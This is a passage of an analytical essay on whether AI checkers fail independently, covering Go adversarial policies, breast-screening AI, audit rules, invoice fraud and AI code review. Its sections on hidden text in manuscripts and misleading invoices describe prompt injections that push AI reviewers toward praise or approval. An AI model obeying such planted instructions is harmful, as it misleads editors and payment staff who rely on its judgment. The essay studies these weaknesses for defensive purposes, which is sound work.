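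A fraudster can change the invoice but not the reviewers' internal code, so the failed transfers are only limited reassurance for a payment department. Results can also vary with the type of deception. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) tested three systems that judged whether passages answered a search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mostly resisted two types of misleading passage that often fooled both of the others, but some passages fooled all three.

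### A weakness that several Go programs shared

A low transfer rate doesn't prove that two models have different weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary, a program trained to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human, although most amateurs could beat the adversary. It won by steering the game into a type of position that KataGo misjudged. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost, so its confidence gave no warning.

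Without further training, the program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs, probably because it chose its moves as if they would reply like KataGo. But a Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero. Other people later used it against ELF OpenGo and two more programs. A tester who looked only at the trained program's win rates could have wrongly concluded that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo didn't have the weakness.

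### Hidden text in manuscripts

Some peer reviewers now give manuscripts to AI models, and some authors have tried to exploit this. In July 2025, 18 manuscripts on a preprint website were found to contain instructions to AI reviewers, hidden by methods such as white text. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that ten asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, two asked for both and three listed strengths to praise. It also reports that one author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who used AI improperly.

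These requests may not have achieved much. When *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of them, the model ignored part of it and gave the paper a very positive review even without the request. More careful wording can work. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on manipulated manuscripts, summarises a study in which text hidden in 26 rejected conference papers reliably changed the tone of commercial models' reviews or disrupted them. It also notes that many services join their own instructions, the user's request and the document into one text. Models from different developers can therefore have this weakness for the same reason.

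The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) forbids authors to insert text meant to manipulate AI reviewers (ICML, *Peer-review Ethics*). In 2026 its organisers used hidden text themselves to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any AI model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They found 795 reviews that broke this agreement, about 1% of all reviews, written by 506 people. They rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers.

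In the organisers' preliminary tests, the hidden instruction worked more than 80% of the time on most models. An editor who asked several of these models for independent reviews would probably have received the planted phrases from more than one. The instruction was harmless, though, and models might more often ignore a request for undeserved praise.

Another large AI conference, NeurIPS, planted similar text in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had hidden the text. He withdrew the objection after finding such text in a second paper. For the same reason, a company that plants false invoices should give staff someone to ask before they accuse a supplier.

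### Which remedies remove the shared weakness

| Remedy | Effect on the shared weakness | What an opponent can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | Removes it only if the new model doesn't have it | Any weakness common to both models |
| Outside record | Bypasses it wherever the record settles the question | Access to the record |
| Fixed rule | Blocks the one trick it covers | Tricks nobody has found yet |
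| Random assignment of reviewers | Leaves it in place but makes it harder to target | Inputs that mislead most of the pool |
| Human reader | Adds a judge who usually doesn't have it | Human mistakes and unreported use of AI |

Adding a model helps most when it works differently from the others, but that difference can reduce accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an unusual type of network, which was wrong on 55.4% of altered images. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, so they could have been flagged for a person to check. It was also unsure about many ordinary images, with an average confidence of 60.6%. The ICML result suggests that another chatbot would add little protection against hidden text.

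For payments, the best first check is against an outside record. If ordinary software compares the account number on an invoice with one the company confirmed by telephone last year, no wording on the invoice can influence the comparison. Journal editors have fewer such records because authors usually supply both the manuscript and the data.

Fixed rules are useful against known tricks. *ChatGPT* describes a tool that compares the text stored in a file with the text a reader sees on the page and flags any difference. The tool can be expensive to run on many documents, and its results depend on how accurately software reads the page.

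In the Go experiments, a rule of this kind and a later repair each made the next attack need more computing, but neither prevented it. The first program that Wang and colleagues trained exploited KataGo's habit of passing too early. When they gave KataGo a rule against this, the program lost all 1,000 games. A new search, using about a hundred times as much computing, found the weakness described above. KataGo's developers added examples of that weakness to its training, which worked at first. After further training, the opposing program won 47% of 400 games against one of the improved versions.

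Random assignment helps if the models in the pool have different weaknesses. Suppose a company randomly draws two reviewers from a pool of five models for each invoice. An invoice that misleads two of the five gets past both reviewers in one draw out of ten, and an invoice that misleads four does so in six out of ten. A resubmitted invoice should go back to the same two reviewers, or the fraudster can keep sending it until it reaches a pair that it misleads.

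Some tricks that mislead models don't work on people. A human reader doesn't see white text on a white page, and amateurs beat the Go program that defeated KataGo. But people may rely on a model even when they are supposed to work without one. ICML caught 506 reviewers using AI after they had agreed not to. If a clerk approves an invoice after reading only a model's summary of it, a trick that misled the model has misled the clerk too.

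### Running the test

The testers should not be the people who set up the panel. They need roughly what a fraudster could obtain, including access to the same commercial models, and should work on a copy of the payment system so that no money leaves the company. They first write false invoices that get past one reviewer and count how many also get past the others unchanged. They then adapt the invoices to mislead the whole panel. The Go results show why testing with unchanged invoices isn't enough.

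Given enough time, the testers will probably get a misleading input past the panel, so the company should record how many attempts and hours that took, as well as the share of attempts that passed. A trick that takes two weeks to find and works once may not be worth a fraudster's effort. If a trick works on every later invoice, the company should block it, however long it took to find, and have the testers start again.

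## AI as a second reader in medical screening

Breast screening offers better evidence about AI checkers than most fields do. Clinics record each radiologist's verdict separately, and a cancer that everyone missed is usually discovered within a few years. Several countries have also let AI do part of the second radiologist's work, in studies covering hundreds of thousands of women.

### Two radiologists and one set of images

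*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) studied Norway's screening programme, in which two radiologists separately score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a score of 2 or more, the case goes to a joint meeting, where readers discuss it to remove false alarms. English centres call this second stage arbitration, and some also use it when both readers wanted a recall.

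In a Dutch region, adding a second radiologist raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 3.0% to 3.6%, according to *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*.

The Dutch readers were blinded, so neither could see the other's verdict. Practice varies elsewhere. European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding, and British reporting systems let the second reader see the first reader's verdict, as *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 382,490 English women whose second reader was blinded with 736,701 whose second reader was not. When the first reader wanted a recall, blinded second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time and unblinded ones 33.0%. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, blinding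 made almost no difference.

Second readers therefore copied the first reader's decisions to recall a woman, but not decisions to clear her. At centres that arbitrate only disagreements, a copied recall skips arbitration. Of the women recalled after unblinded reading, 20.6% had cancer, compared with 22.1% after blinded reading. Cancer detection was about the same. Part of the gap in those percentages may come from other differences between centres, because first readers, who had no verdict to copy, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded.

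### How often both radiologists miss the same cancer

In an Oslo trial, four radiologists independently read each woman's images. Two of them used ordinary flat mammograms, one with the help of older software that marks suspicious spots. The other two also had three-dimensional images. Skaane, Østerås and colleagues (2023) analysed the misses in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*. The four readers together found cancer in 230 women, and the two who used flat images divided those cancers as follows:

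| | Reader B found it | Reader B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A found it | 123 | 23 | 146 |
| Reader A missed it | 29 | 55 | 84 |
| Total | 152 | 78 | 230 |

If their misses had been independent, Readers A and B would both have missed about 28 cancers. They both missed 55, which gives an error correlation of 0.51, higher than the 0.4 in the invoice example. Reader B caught only 35% of the cancers Reader A missed. The true overlap is probably larger, because the 230 cancers don't include any that all four readers missed.

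Norwegian screening records also suggest that two radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. Of 3,024 cancers found at screening, only one of the two radiologists flagged 697, so each missed roughly 13% of the cancers that the other flagged. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 50 cancers. Over the next two years, doctors diagnosed cancer in 735 women whom both radiologists had cleared. Many of those tumours were invisible or absent at screening, but Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20% to 25% of such cancers were visible on the earlier images. At that rate, both radiologists would have missed 150 to 180 visible cancers, about three times as many as expected from independent misses, although the reviewers had hindsight.

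Carelessness explains only part of why both Oslo readers missed the same 55 cancers. Four radiologists later re-examined these cancers and judged that 27 should have been caught on the two-dimensional images. Another 19 showed only vague signs on those images, and nine were not visible at all. Colleagues with three-dimensional images had found all 55. Another reader of the two-dimensional images, human or AI, could have found perhaps half of them, and the rest needed different evidence.

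### Where the AI goes

A clinic can use AI in several positions, and each affects independence differently.

| Role of the AI | What happens | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the second reader | One radiologist and the AI judge separately | Both verdicts stay independent until someone settles a disagreement |
| Sorts the cases | One radiologist reads low-scoring images, two read high-scoring ones | A cancer that the AI underrates loses a human reader |
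| Marks suspicious areas | The radiologist sees the marks while reading | The radiologist's verdict partly repeats the AI's |
| Alerts after a reading | The AI objects once a radiologist has called an image normal | The radiologist's initial verdict is independent, the revised one is not |
| Acts as a third reader | Two radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, and it can send further cases to their meeting | All three verdicts stay independent, but nobody saves reading time |

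When the AI scores a cancer too low, sorting leaves it to one radiologist instead of two. At the Oslo rates, a single radiologist misses about 35% of cancers and two together miss 24%. Cancers that the AI scores too low are probably harder for people to spot as well. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* adds that sorting can unconsciously change how readily a radiologist raises an alarm, because the pile contains more or fewer cancers than usual.

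### The Swedish MASAI trial

MASAI is the largest randomised test of AI in breast screening to date. It combined sorting with detection support, in which software helps the radiologist find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 with AI and 52,872 with ordinary double reading. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in an interim analysis, about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to only one radiologist each.

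The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not called back) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

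The detection rates come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports a 44.2% reduction in reading work.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the AI-supported method would increase interval cancers by less than 20% compared with double reading. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the method passed. The 12% reduction could be due to chance, since it amounts to about 82 interval cancers against 93. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 centimetres or more advanced (38 against 48), but the researchers report those counts only descriptively.

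The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is statistically stronger (p = 0.031), but about two-thirds of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, interprets the additional detections more favourably because most of these cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

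The programme dropped the second radiologist from most readings without doing worse, probably in part because the second radiologist was never very independent of the first, as the Oslo figures suggest. It therefore lost less than halving the reading work would imply. The AI may also have caught things that people tend to miss, or its support may have made each radiologist more alert. MASAI tested sorting and support together, so its results can't separate these explanations.

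Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), points out that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists with moderate to high experience.

### Alerts after the radiologist has decided

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use software from the German company Vara. Before anyone read the images, the software labelled the least suspicious 56.7% "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if a radiologist had called the image normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second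 look.

In the AI group of 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. As a result, they diagnosed 204 cancers that Eisemann and colleagues say the programme would otherwise have missed. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in images that the AI had labelled normal, so the radiologists and the AI each caught some of the other's errors.

After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when AI was used and 5.7 when it wasn't, a rise of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with about the same recall rate. The 204 cancers found through alerts that came after an unaided reading amount to 0.8 per 1,000, so these alerts could account for most of the increase. More than half of the increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become invasive.

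PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because it did not randomise the women. Some radiologists used the AI software for images labelled normal and switched to their usual program for the rest, which put more cancers in the comparison group. The researchers adjusted their analysis for this, and their checks supported the adjustment. Vara also took part in the study. The 1,156 rejected alerts can't be interpreted until follow-up shows how many of the women they concerned had cancer.

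### Replacing the second radiologist

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested replacing one of two radiologists with AI, and had the radiologists and AI assess the same women. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that adding AI as a third reader found more cancers than two radiologists alone.

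Two British studies from March 2026, both involving Google staff, examined replacing the second radiologist with Google's mammography system. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the system on past mammograms from 115,973 women. It flagged 25% of those who later had an interval cancer, but marked the exact spot in only 58% of these cases. In a simulation, one radiologist and the AI together caught 231 cancers that two radiologists had missed and missed 40 that the two had caught, raising detection by 17.7%.

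That gain nearly vanished when people settled the disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate real cases from 45,602 women. The percentages are low because the study's 723 cancers include those that doctors found up to 39 months later.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI |
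|---|---|---|
| Cancers that at least one reader flagged | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women that at least one reader flagged | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| Healthy women recalled after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, replacing a radiologist with the AI cut the number of cancers that both readers missed from about 320 to 250. After arbitration, the advantage fell to about nine cancers. The arbitrators had overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls, 80 of them for cancers that would otherwise be found only later.

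The arbitrators often had reason to doubt the AI. In 36 of the 84 cases where the location was known, it had marked the wrong place. But the arbitrators were looking at the same images, with the same training, as the radiologists who had missed the cancer. Norway's all-human system has a similar weakness, since 117 of its 911 interval cancers were in women whom a reader had flagged but who were then cleared at a meeting. A further test, such as an ultrasound, would give the arbitrators new evidence but would mean calling back more healthy women.

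The AI halved the number of first-stage readings by people, but it increased arbitrations by 142% at the centre that reviewed only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that reviewed every proposed recall.

### When radiologists follow the AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and overlook information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

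| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the radiologists had judged independently, the two columns would be nearly equal for cases of similar difficulty. The experiment measured agreement with a category, not missed cancers, and it used no real product, so the percentages don't apply directly to clinical practice. They do show how strongly a visible suggestion can lead a reader to make the same errors as the machine.

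*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false AI marks on brain scans influenced inexperienced readers more than very experienced ones. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans unremarkable when they worked alone, but 23.3% when the AI marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable in both cases. The study had only nine readers and 20 scans.

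People may still trust an AI less than they trust a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists read images from 220 women that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The odds that they overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, mainly because they rejected its false alarms. They also corrected more mistakes when they knew whether a person or the AI had read the images first. These radiologists had learned about the AI's common failures beforehand, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch's study had just watched their AI get ten cases right.

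The same radiologists were much worse at catching missed cancers. They found the cancer in only 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader, human or AI, had missed it. Unlike a wrong mark, a missed cancer leaves a sceptical reader no mark to examine. Final accuracy was also lower after the AI than after a person, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI had raised so many false alarms.

Recording each verdict before sharing any other is therefore a precaution for radiologists and AI too. PRAIM's alerts appeared only after the radiologist had recorded a verdict, but its "normal" labels were already visible in the list of cases. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on images labeled "normal" and 67 seconds on the rest. Easier images take less time anyway, but Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that automation bias may partly explain the labels' effect.

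### One AI with one person, two AIs, and one product for a whole country

An AI and a radiologist can make different mistakes because they reach their verdicts differently. In Oslo, readers missed 28 spiky tumours that showed up only on the three-dimensional images and that a colleague caught. They had spent less time on 13 of them than they typically spent on a healthy woman's images. Software doesn't rush at the end of a long batch, but it may still learn some human blind spots, since Vara's training labels came partly from radiologists' reports. Biopsies and later screenings corrected some of those labels, which gave the software information the original radiologists lacked.

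Two AI readers lose much of the benefit of a second reading. Two copies of one product would normally give the same image the same score, so the second adds nothing. Products from different makers might do better. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* reports on an international competition in which no single algorithm outperformed US radiologists, but combining the top algorithms with one radiologist's assessment improved accuracy. That result supports using products from different makers alongside a radiologist, but it doesn't show how often the algorithms missed the same cancers.

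A programme that wants to replace both radiologists with AI needs to know whether two AI models overlook the same cancers more often than two radiologists do. The data to count the cancers both models miss exist, because the Norwegian study *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* ran two AI models on the same 129,385 examinations, including 739 with cancers found at screening and 208 followed by an interval cancer. Until someone publishes the comparison with radiologists for the products on offer, using two AI readers from different makers is riskier than using one AI and one person.

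The English centres that Cooper and colleagues studied had 420 second readers, each with their own bad habits. If one AI product replaced them all, any blind spot it had would affect every woman it screened. Kelly and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they ran Google's system silently at two London services. They had set its threshold using images from 2016, and in 2023 it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Both services had this problem at once, and a human second reader would not have had it.

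The researchers noticed the excess recalls within about two weeks, because recalls are easy to count. If the system had become too lenient, the missed cancers would have emerged over the following three years. A national programme could find such a fault sooner by having two radiologists read a random sample of images without AI, and by running another maker's product on the same sample. It could also install each software update at a few sites first, since Vara's system received ten updates during PRAIM.

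## Financial audit and two-person approval

Company accounts and large payments already require independent checks. The rules define independence by the checker's ties to the party being checked, and their drafters did not have in mind two reviewers that run on the same model.

### What the rules mean by independence

The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants requires an auditor to be independent of the client in mind and in appearance. An audit firm cannot own shares in its client, and nobody on the audit team can be married to the person who runs the client's finances. The code also covers the "self-review threat", the risk that accountants may judge their own firm's earlier work too kindly. This threat would arise if an audit firm built the agent that prepares a client's accounts. The rule is much harder to apply when the auditor and the client rent the same model from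 another company, since neither did the other's work. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe independence in the professional codes as a matter of people and money.

Approval rules require a second person for risky acts. In most large companies, the employee who enters a supplier's bank details cannot also approve payments to that supplier. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, an amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed the Act's duties for these systems to 2 December 2027.

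Article 14(5) comes close to requiring that the checkers' errors be independent, because each person must verify the match separately. Two AI agents could not satisfy it. But two officers who each showed the photographs to the same AI assistant would seem to meet its wording, and both could repeat the assistant's mistake.

US bank supervisors expect "effective challenge" of the statistical models that banks use, for instance to estimate losses on loans. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a text from 2011, defines this as critical analysis by objective experts. These experts need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get things changed. The guidance also advises banks to consider risks that arise when several models rely on common assumptions, data or methods. None of the other texts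 comes closer to the problem of a shared base model, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance. The guidance is not enforceable, although supervisors can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

### How auditors and their clients use AI

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its first inquiries about generative AI went mostly to larger firms, some of which said their staff could use it for administrative documents and first drafts of memos, according to the accounting news site Going Concern. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that by 2026 auditors were increasingly moving AI from experiments to live audits, although much of the wider market was still waiting.

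Audit clients are using AI too. Para's *SEC'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026) covers a December 2026 statement from the chief accountant's office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The office found that companies mainly used AI for accounting research and document review, but that some had begun to use it for closing the books and in internal controls. A survey by the audit firm BDO, covered in NewsBreak's *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance*, found that companies were using AI in the estimates and judgments that external auditors review. An auditor may therefore use AI to examine a figure that AI helped to produce.

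Auditors can find out whether they and their client use the same AI model. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, describes advice from the American Institute of CPAs that auditors should establish early how far a client relies on AI in its financial reporting. Accounting Today quotes a PCAOB official as saying that inspectors ask audit firms where they, and sometimes their clients, use AI. When auditors ask clients about AI use, they can also request the name of each model and compare it with the models in their own firm's tools.

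Figures on suppliers are only a rough guide to how often an auditor and its client would use the same base model. An audit firm whose tools run on GPT would share a supplier with about three in four of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey, but those firms may not use GPT to prepare their accounts.

Regulators have said more about human responsibility than about shared models. The SEC's accountants stated that a company's management cannot pass responsibility for its accounts to a technology supplier. *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job. The Californian accountants' association CalCPA notes that the board's recent amendments on technology do not specifically cover AI. *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports a November 2025 speech in which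 a board member said the PCAOB had fallen behind. *AI And Technology In Audit* (Grant Thornton Malta, 2026) describes a guide that the international standard-setter for audits published in November 2026, which adds no new requirements. Even when a named person is responsible for mistakes, that person still needs to know whether the two tools would make the same ones.

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) suggests in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that audit firms have one model review another's work, because different models may have different capabilities and biases. It adds that even the same model can give a "meaningful review" of its own output if its instructions set different priorities. The FRC offers no measurements for either claim. A second pass can catch a slip that the model wouldn't repeat, but changing the instructions did little to reduce the overlap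 in errors among Kohli's AI judges or among Nogueira's AI-written programs. The passage also concerns the auditor's own tools, so both models work for the auditor.

In one of the FRC's invented examples, a tool scores a client's contracts for the risk that the client has recorded revenue wrongly, and the auditors test the contracts with high scores. Nobody checks the scores contract by contract. If the client's accounting agent and the auditor's tool run on the same model, both could overlook the same unusual refund clause. The client would then record the revenue too early, and the auditors would not test the contract. The FRC wants auditors to stay alert for signs of trouble in the contracts the tool passed over. A firm could go further and test a few low-scoring contracts chosen at random.

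In the other example, a tool summarises a client's board minutes, and the auditors must still read the minutes themselves. That saves less time, but the auditors don't miss something just because the tool left it out.

### One false invoice

Suppose a valve maker bills a company $48,000 for an order that arrived in full, and the company pays. Three weeks later, a fraudster sends the company a copy of the invoice with a new invoice number and bank account. A note at the bottom claims that the supplier has changed banks and that this version replaces the earlier one.

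The company's payment agent reads the file, finds the order and the delivery receipt, sees that the quantities and prices agree, and drafts the payment. The approval agent, which runs on a model from the same family, reads the same file, accepts the explanation about the bank and approves the payment. At year-end, the company's internal auditors use an agent from that family to recheck some payments. It finds that the invoice agrees with the order and the payment log, and raises no objection. All three agents relied on a note that the fraudster wrote.

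Suppose the company changes only the approval agent's model, to one from another developer. The new agent may be more suspicious of a change of bank, but it still has only the same documents, and an honest supplier that had changed banks would send a similar note.

The company can change only the evidence and keep the approval agent's model. Before the agent sees the invoice, ordinary software compares the account number with the one the company confirmed by telephone when it took on the supplier, and compares the order with past payments. Both comparisons find a problem, so the payment stops. This works only if the payment agent cannot edit the supplier's file, because otherwise it may read the note and update the account number, removing the mismatch. The auditors could also ask the valve maker for a statement of its account, which would show one payment where the company's books show two.

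Changing only the person gives a less certain result. A clerk who knows the supplier might call to ask about the new bank, but a busy clerk might accept the note as the agents did. The choice of person matters more if the finance director arranged the false invoice herself. The software would still flag the account number, but a clerk who reports to her might release the payment on her instructions. An approver who answers to the board's audit committee could refuse to release it.

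Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculation covers a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, so their formula can give rough numbers for these changes. The table's baseline is an internal audit team whose agent uses the same model family as the payment agent and reads the provider's ordinary logs. Each percentage is the share of such invoices, among those the payment agent missed, that the audit finds and reports.

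| Change to the audit | Found and reported |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| Records that nobody can alter unnoticed | 5.9% |
| An external firm, still using the same model family | 8.9% |
| A different developer's model and tools | 30.6% |
| Software rules that match invoices, orders and receipts | 60% |
| Software rules and an external firm | 90% |

Tamper-evident records don't help here because nobody altered the log. It accurately records the payment of a false invoice. In this calculation, the software rules find every duplicate, but an internal team again reports only 60% of what it finds. Real rules would miss some duplicates, for example if the fraudster had also taken over the supplier's telephone number. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied two of their assumed inputs within a plausible range, the 5.9% figure ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out anything the human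 auditors would notice without the agent.

A different model is more useful for judgments that no record settles, such as whether a repair bill is reasonable for the work described.

### AI review of AI-written code

Software offers a better test of whether a model overlooks its own mistakes, because a tester can plant a flaw and run the program to confirm that it causes harm. Many teams now use AI both to write code and to review it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that writing code, defending it, and attacking it to find weaknesses should each have a separate source of judgment. Ghanem also co-wrote the audit calculation above, so the two papers don't independently support each other.

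An existing software standard, IEEE 1012, asks for technical, managerial and financial independence between the people who develop a system and the people who verify it. Ghanem objects that two organisations could meet all three conditions while renting the same model. He proposes measuring the independence of each pair of roles directly:

coincident-failure ratio = reviewer's miss rate on the builder's own flaws / reviewer's miss rate on flaws planted independently

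A ratio of 1 means the reviewer misses the builder's flaws at the same rate as anyone else's. Suppose a model's code contains 100 known flaws and a second copy of the model, reviewing the code, misses 40. The same reviewer misses 20 of 100 flaws that other people planted. The ratio is then 2, and twice as many flaws get through as independence would predict.

A high ratio doesn't prove that the two copies share a blind spot, because the builder's real flaws may be subtler than the planted ones. A team can check this by giving both sets of flaws to a reviewer from another developer. If that reviewer's ratio is also about 2, the builder's flaws are probably harder for any reviewer to find. If it is close to 1, the shared model is the likelier cause. Ghanem's proposed experiment includes pairs from different developers and pairs that use conventional checking software. He recommends reporting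 the ratio separately for each type of flaw.

He calls the idea that all three roles fail together an untested hypothesis, and his evidence for it is indirect. One study he cites found security weaknesses in at least 62% of some 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which made broadly the same kinds of error. A reviewer from another developer may therefore have learned to make the same errors, though a model that writes a flaw can sometimes recognise it when asked to check. In another study, renaming parts of a program without changing what it did reversed GPT-4's verdict on its security in about one case in six. GPT-4 is now old, but the result shows that a reviewer can be unreliable even when it shares nothing with the code's author.

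The best evidence for AI reviewers comes from a contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held in 2025. Systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. They also discovered 18 unknown flaws in real open-source software, and the average cost per task was about $152. The organisers chose the planted flaws, so the 14% that the systems missed belongs in the denominator of Ghanem's ratio. Measuring the numerator would require the same systems to search code they had written themselves.

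Ghanem also predicts that the vendor's name will be a much weaker predictor of the ratio than measured overlap in training data and model lineage. Bhardwaj's experiments with pairs of agents are consistent with this, though they used few models. Ghanem would consider the prediction refuted if vendors explained most of the differences between pairs.

Conventional tools can restore some independence. A program that searches for memory errors doesn't share a language model's habits, so it can find an error that both the AI author and the AI reviewer treat as normal. But it checks only what it was written to check. If the specification lets every employee see every salary, the code can pass these checks and still be wrong, which is why Ghanem wants a named person to be responsible for the specification.

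He would let AI merge routine code if tests cover it, a sufficiently different model reviews it and the team can easily undo the change. For code that handles logins, encryption or access rights, a person would approve each change, recording their own judgment before seeing the model's. The order matters because in a controlled study he cites, people who worked with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. By the same criteria, a payments department could let an agent match invoices to orders on its own, because a wrong match is easy to correct. It would hold any transfer to a new bank account until a person had checked the account with the supplier.

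## Peer review, juries and appeals

Peer reviewers, jurors and appeal judges can seldom settle a question by checking an outside record, as a payments clerk can by phoning a supplier about a doubtful invoice. Their value therefore depends mostly on several people judging separately.

### How many reviews AI writes

Peer review has the best figures because some large AI conferences publish their reviews or run experiments on them. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues report that Pangram Labs' detection software classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), or 21%, as fully AI-generated.

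Such figures depend on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares Pangram's software with another detector on about 600 of the papers. Pangram's software classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, and the other detector classed 5%. The second detector put far more reviews in a middle group for reviews polished by AI, which can still contain a person's own judgment.

Bans on AI reduce its use but don't end it. At the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, some reviewers could not use AI at all, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram's software classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37.0% under the looser rule. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway.

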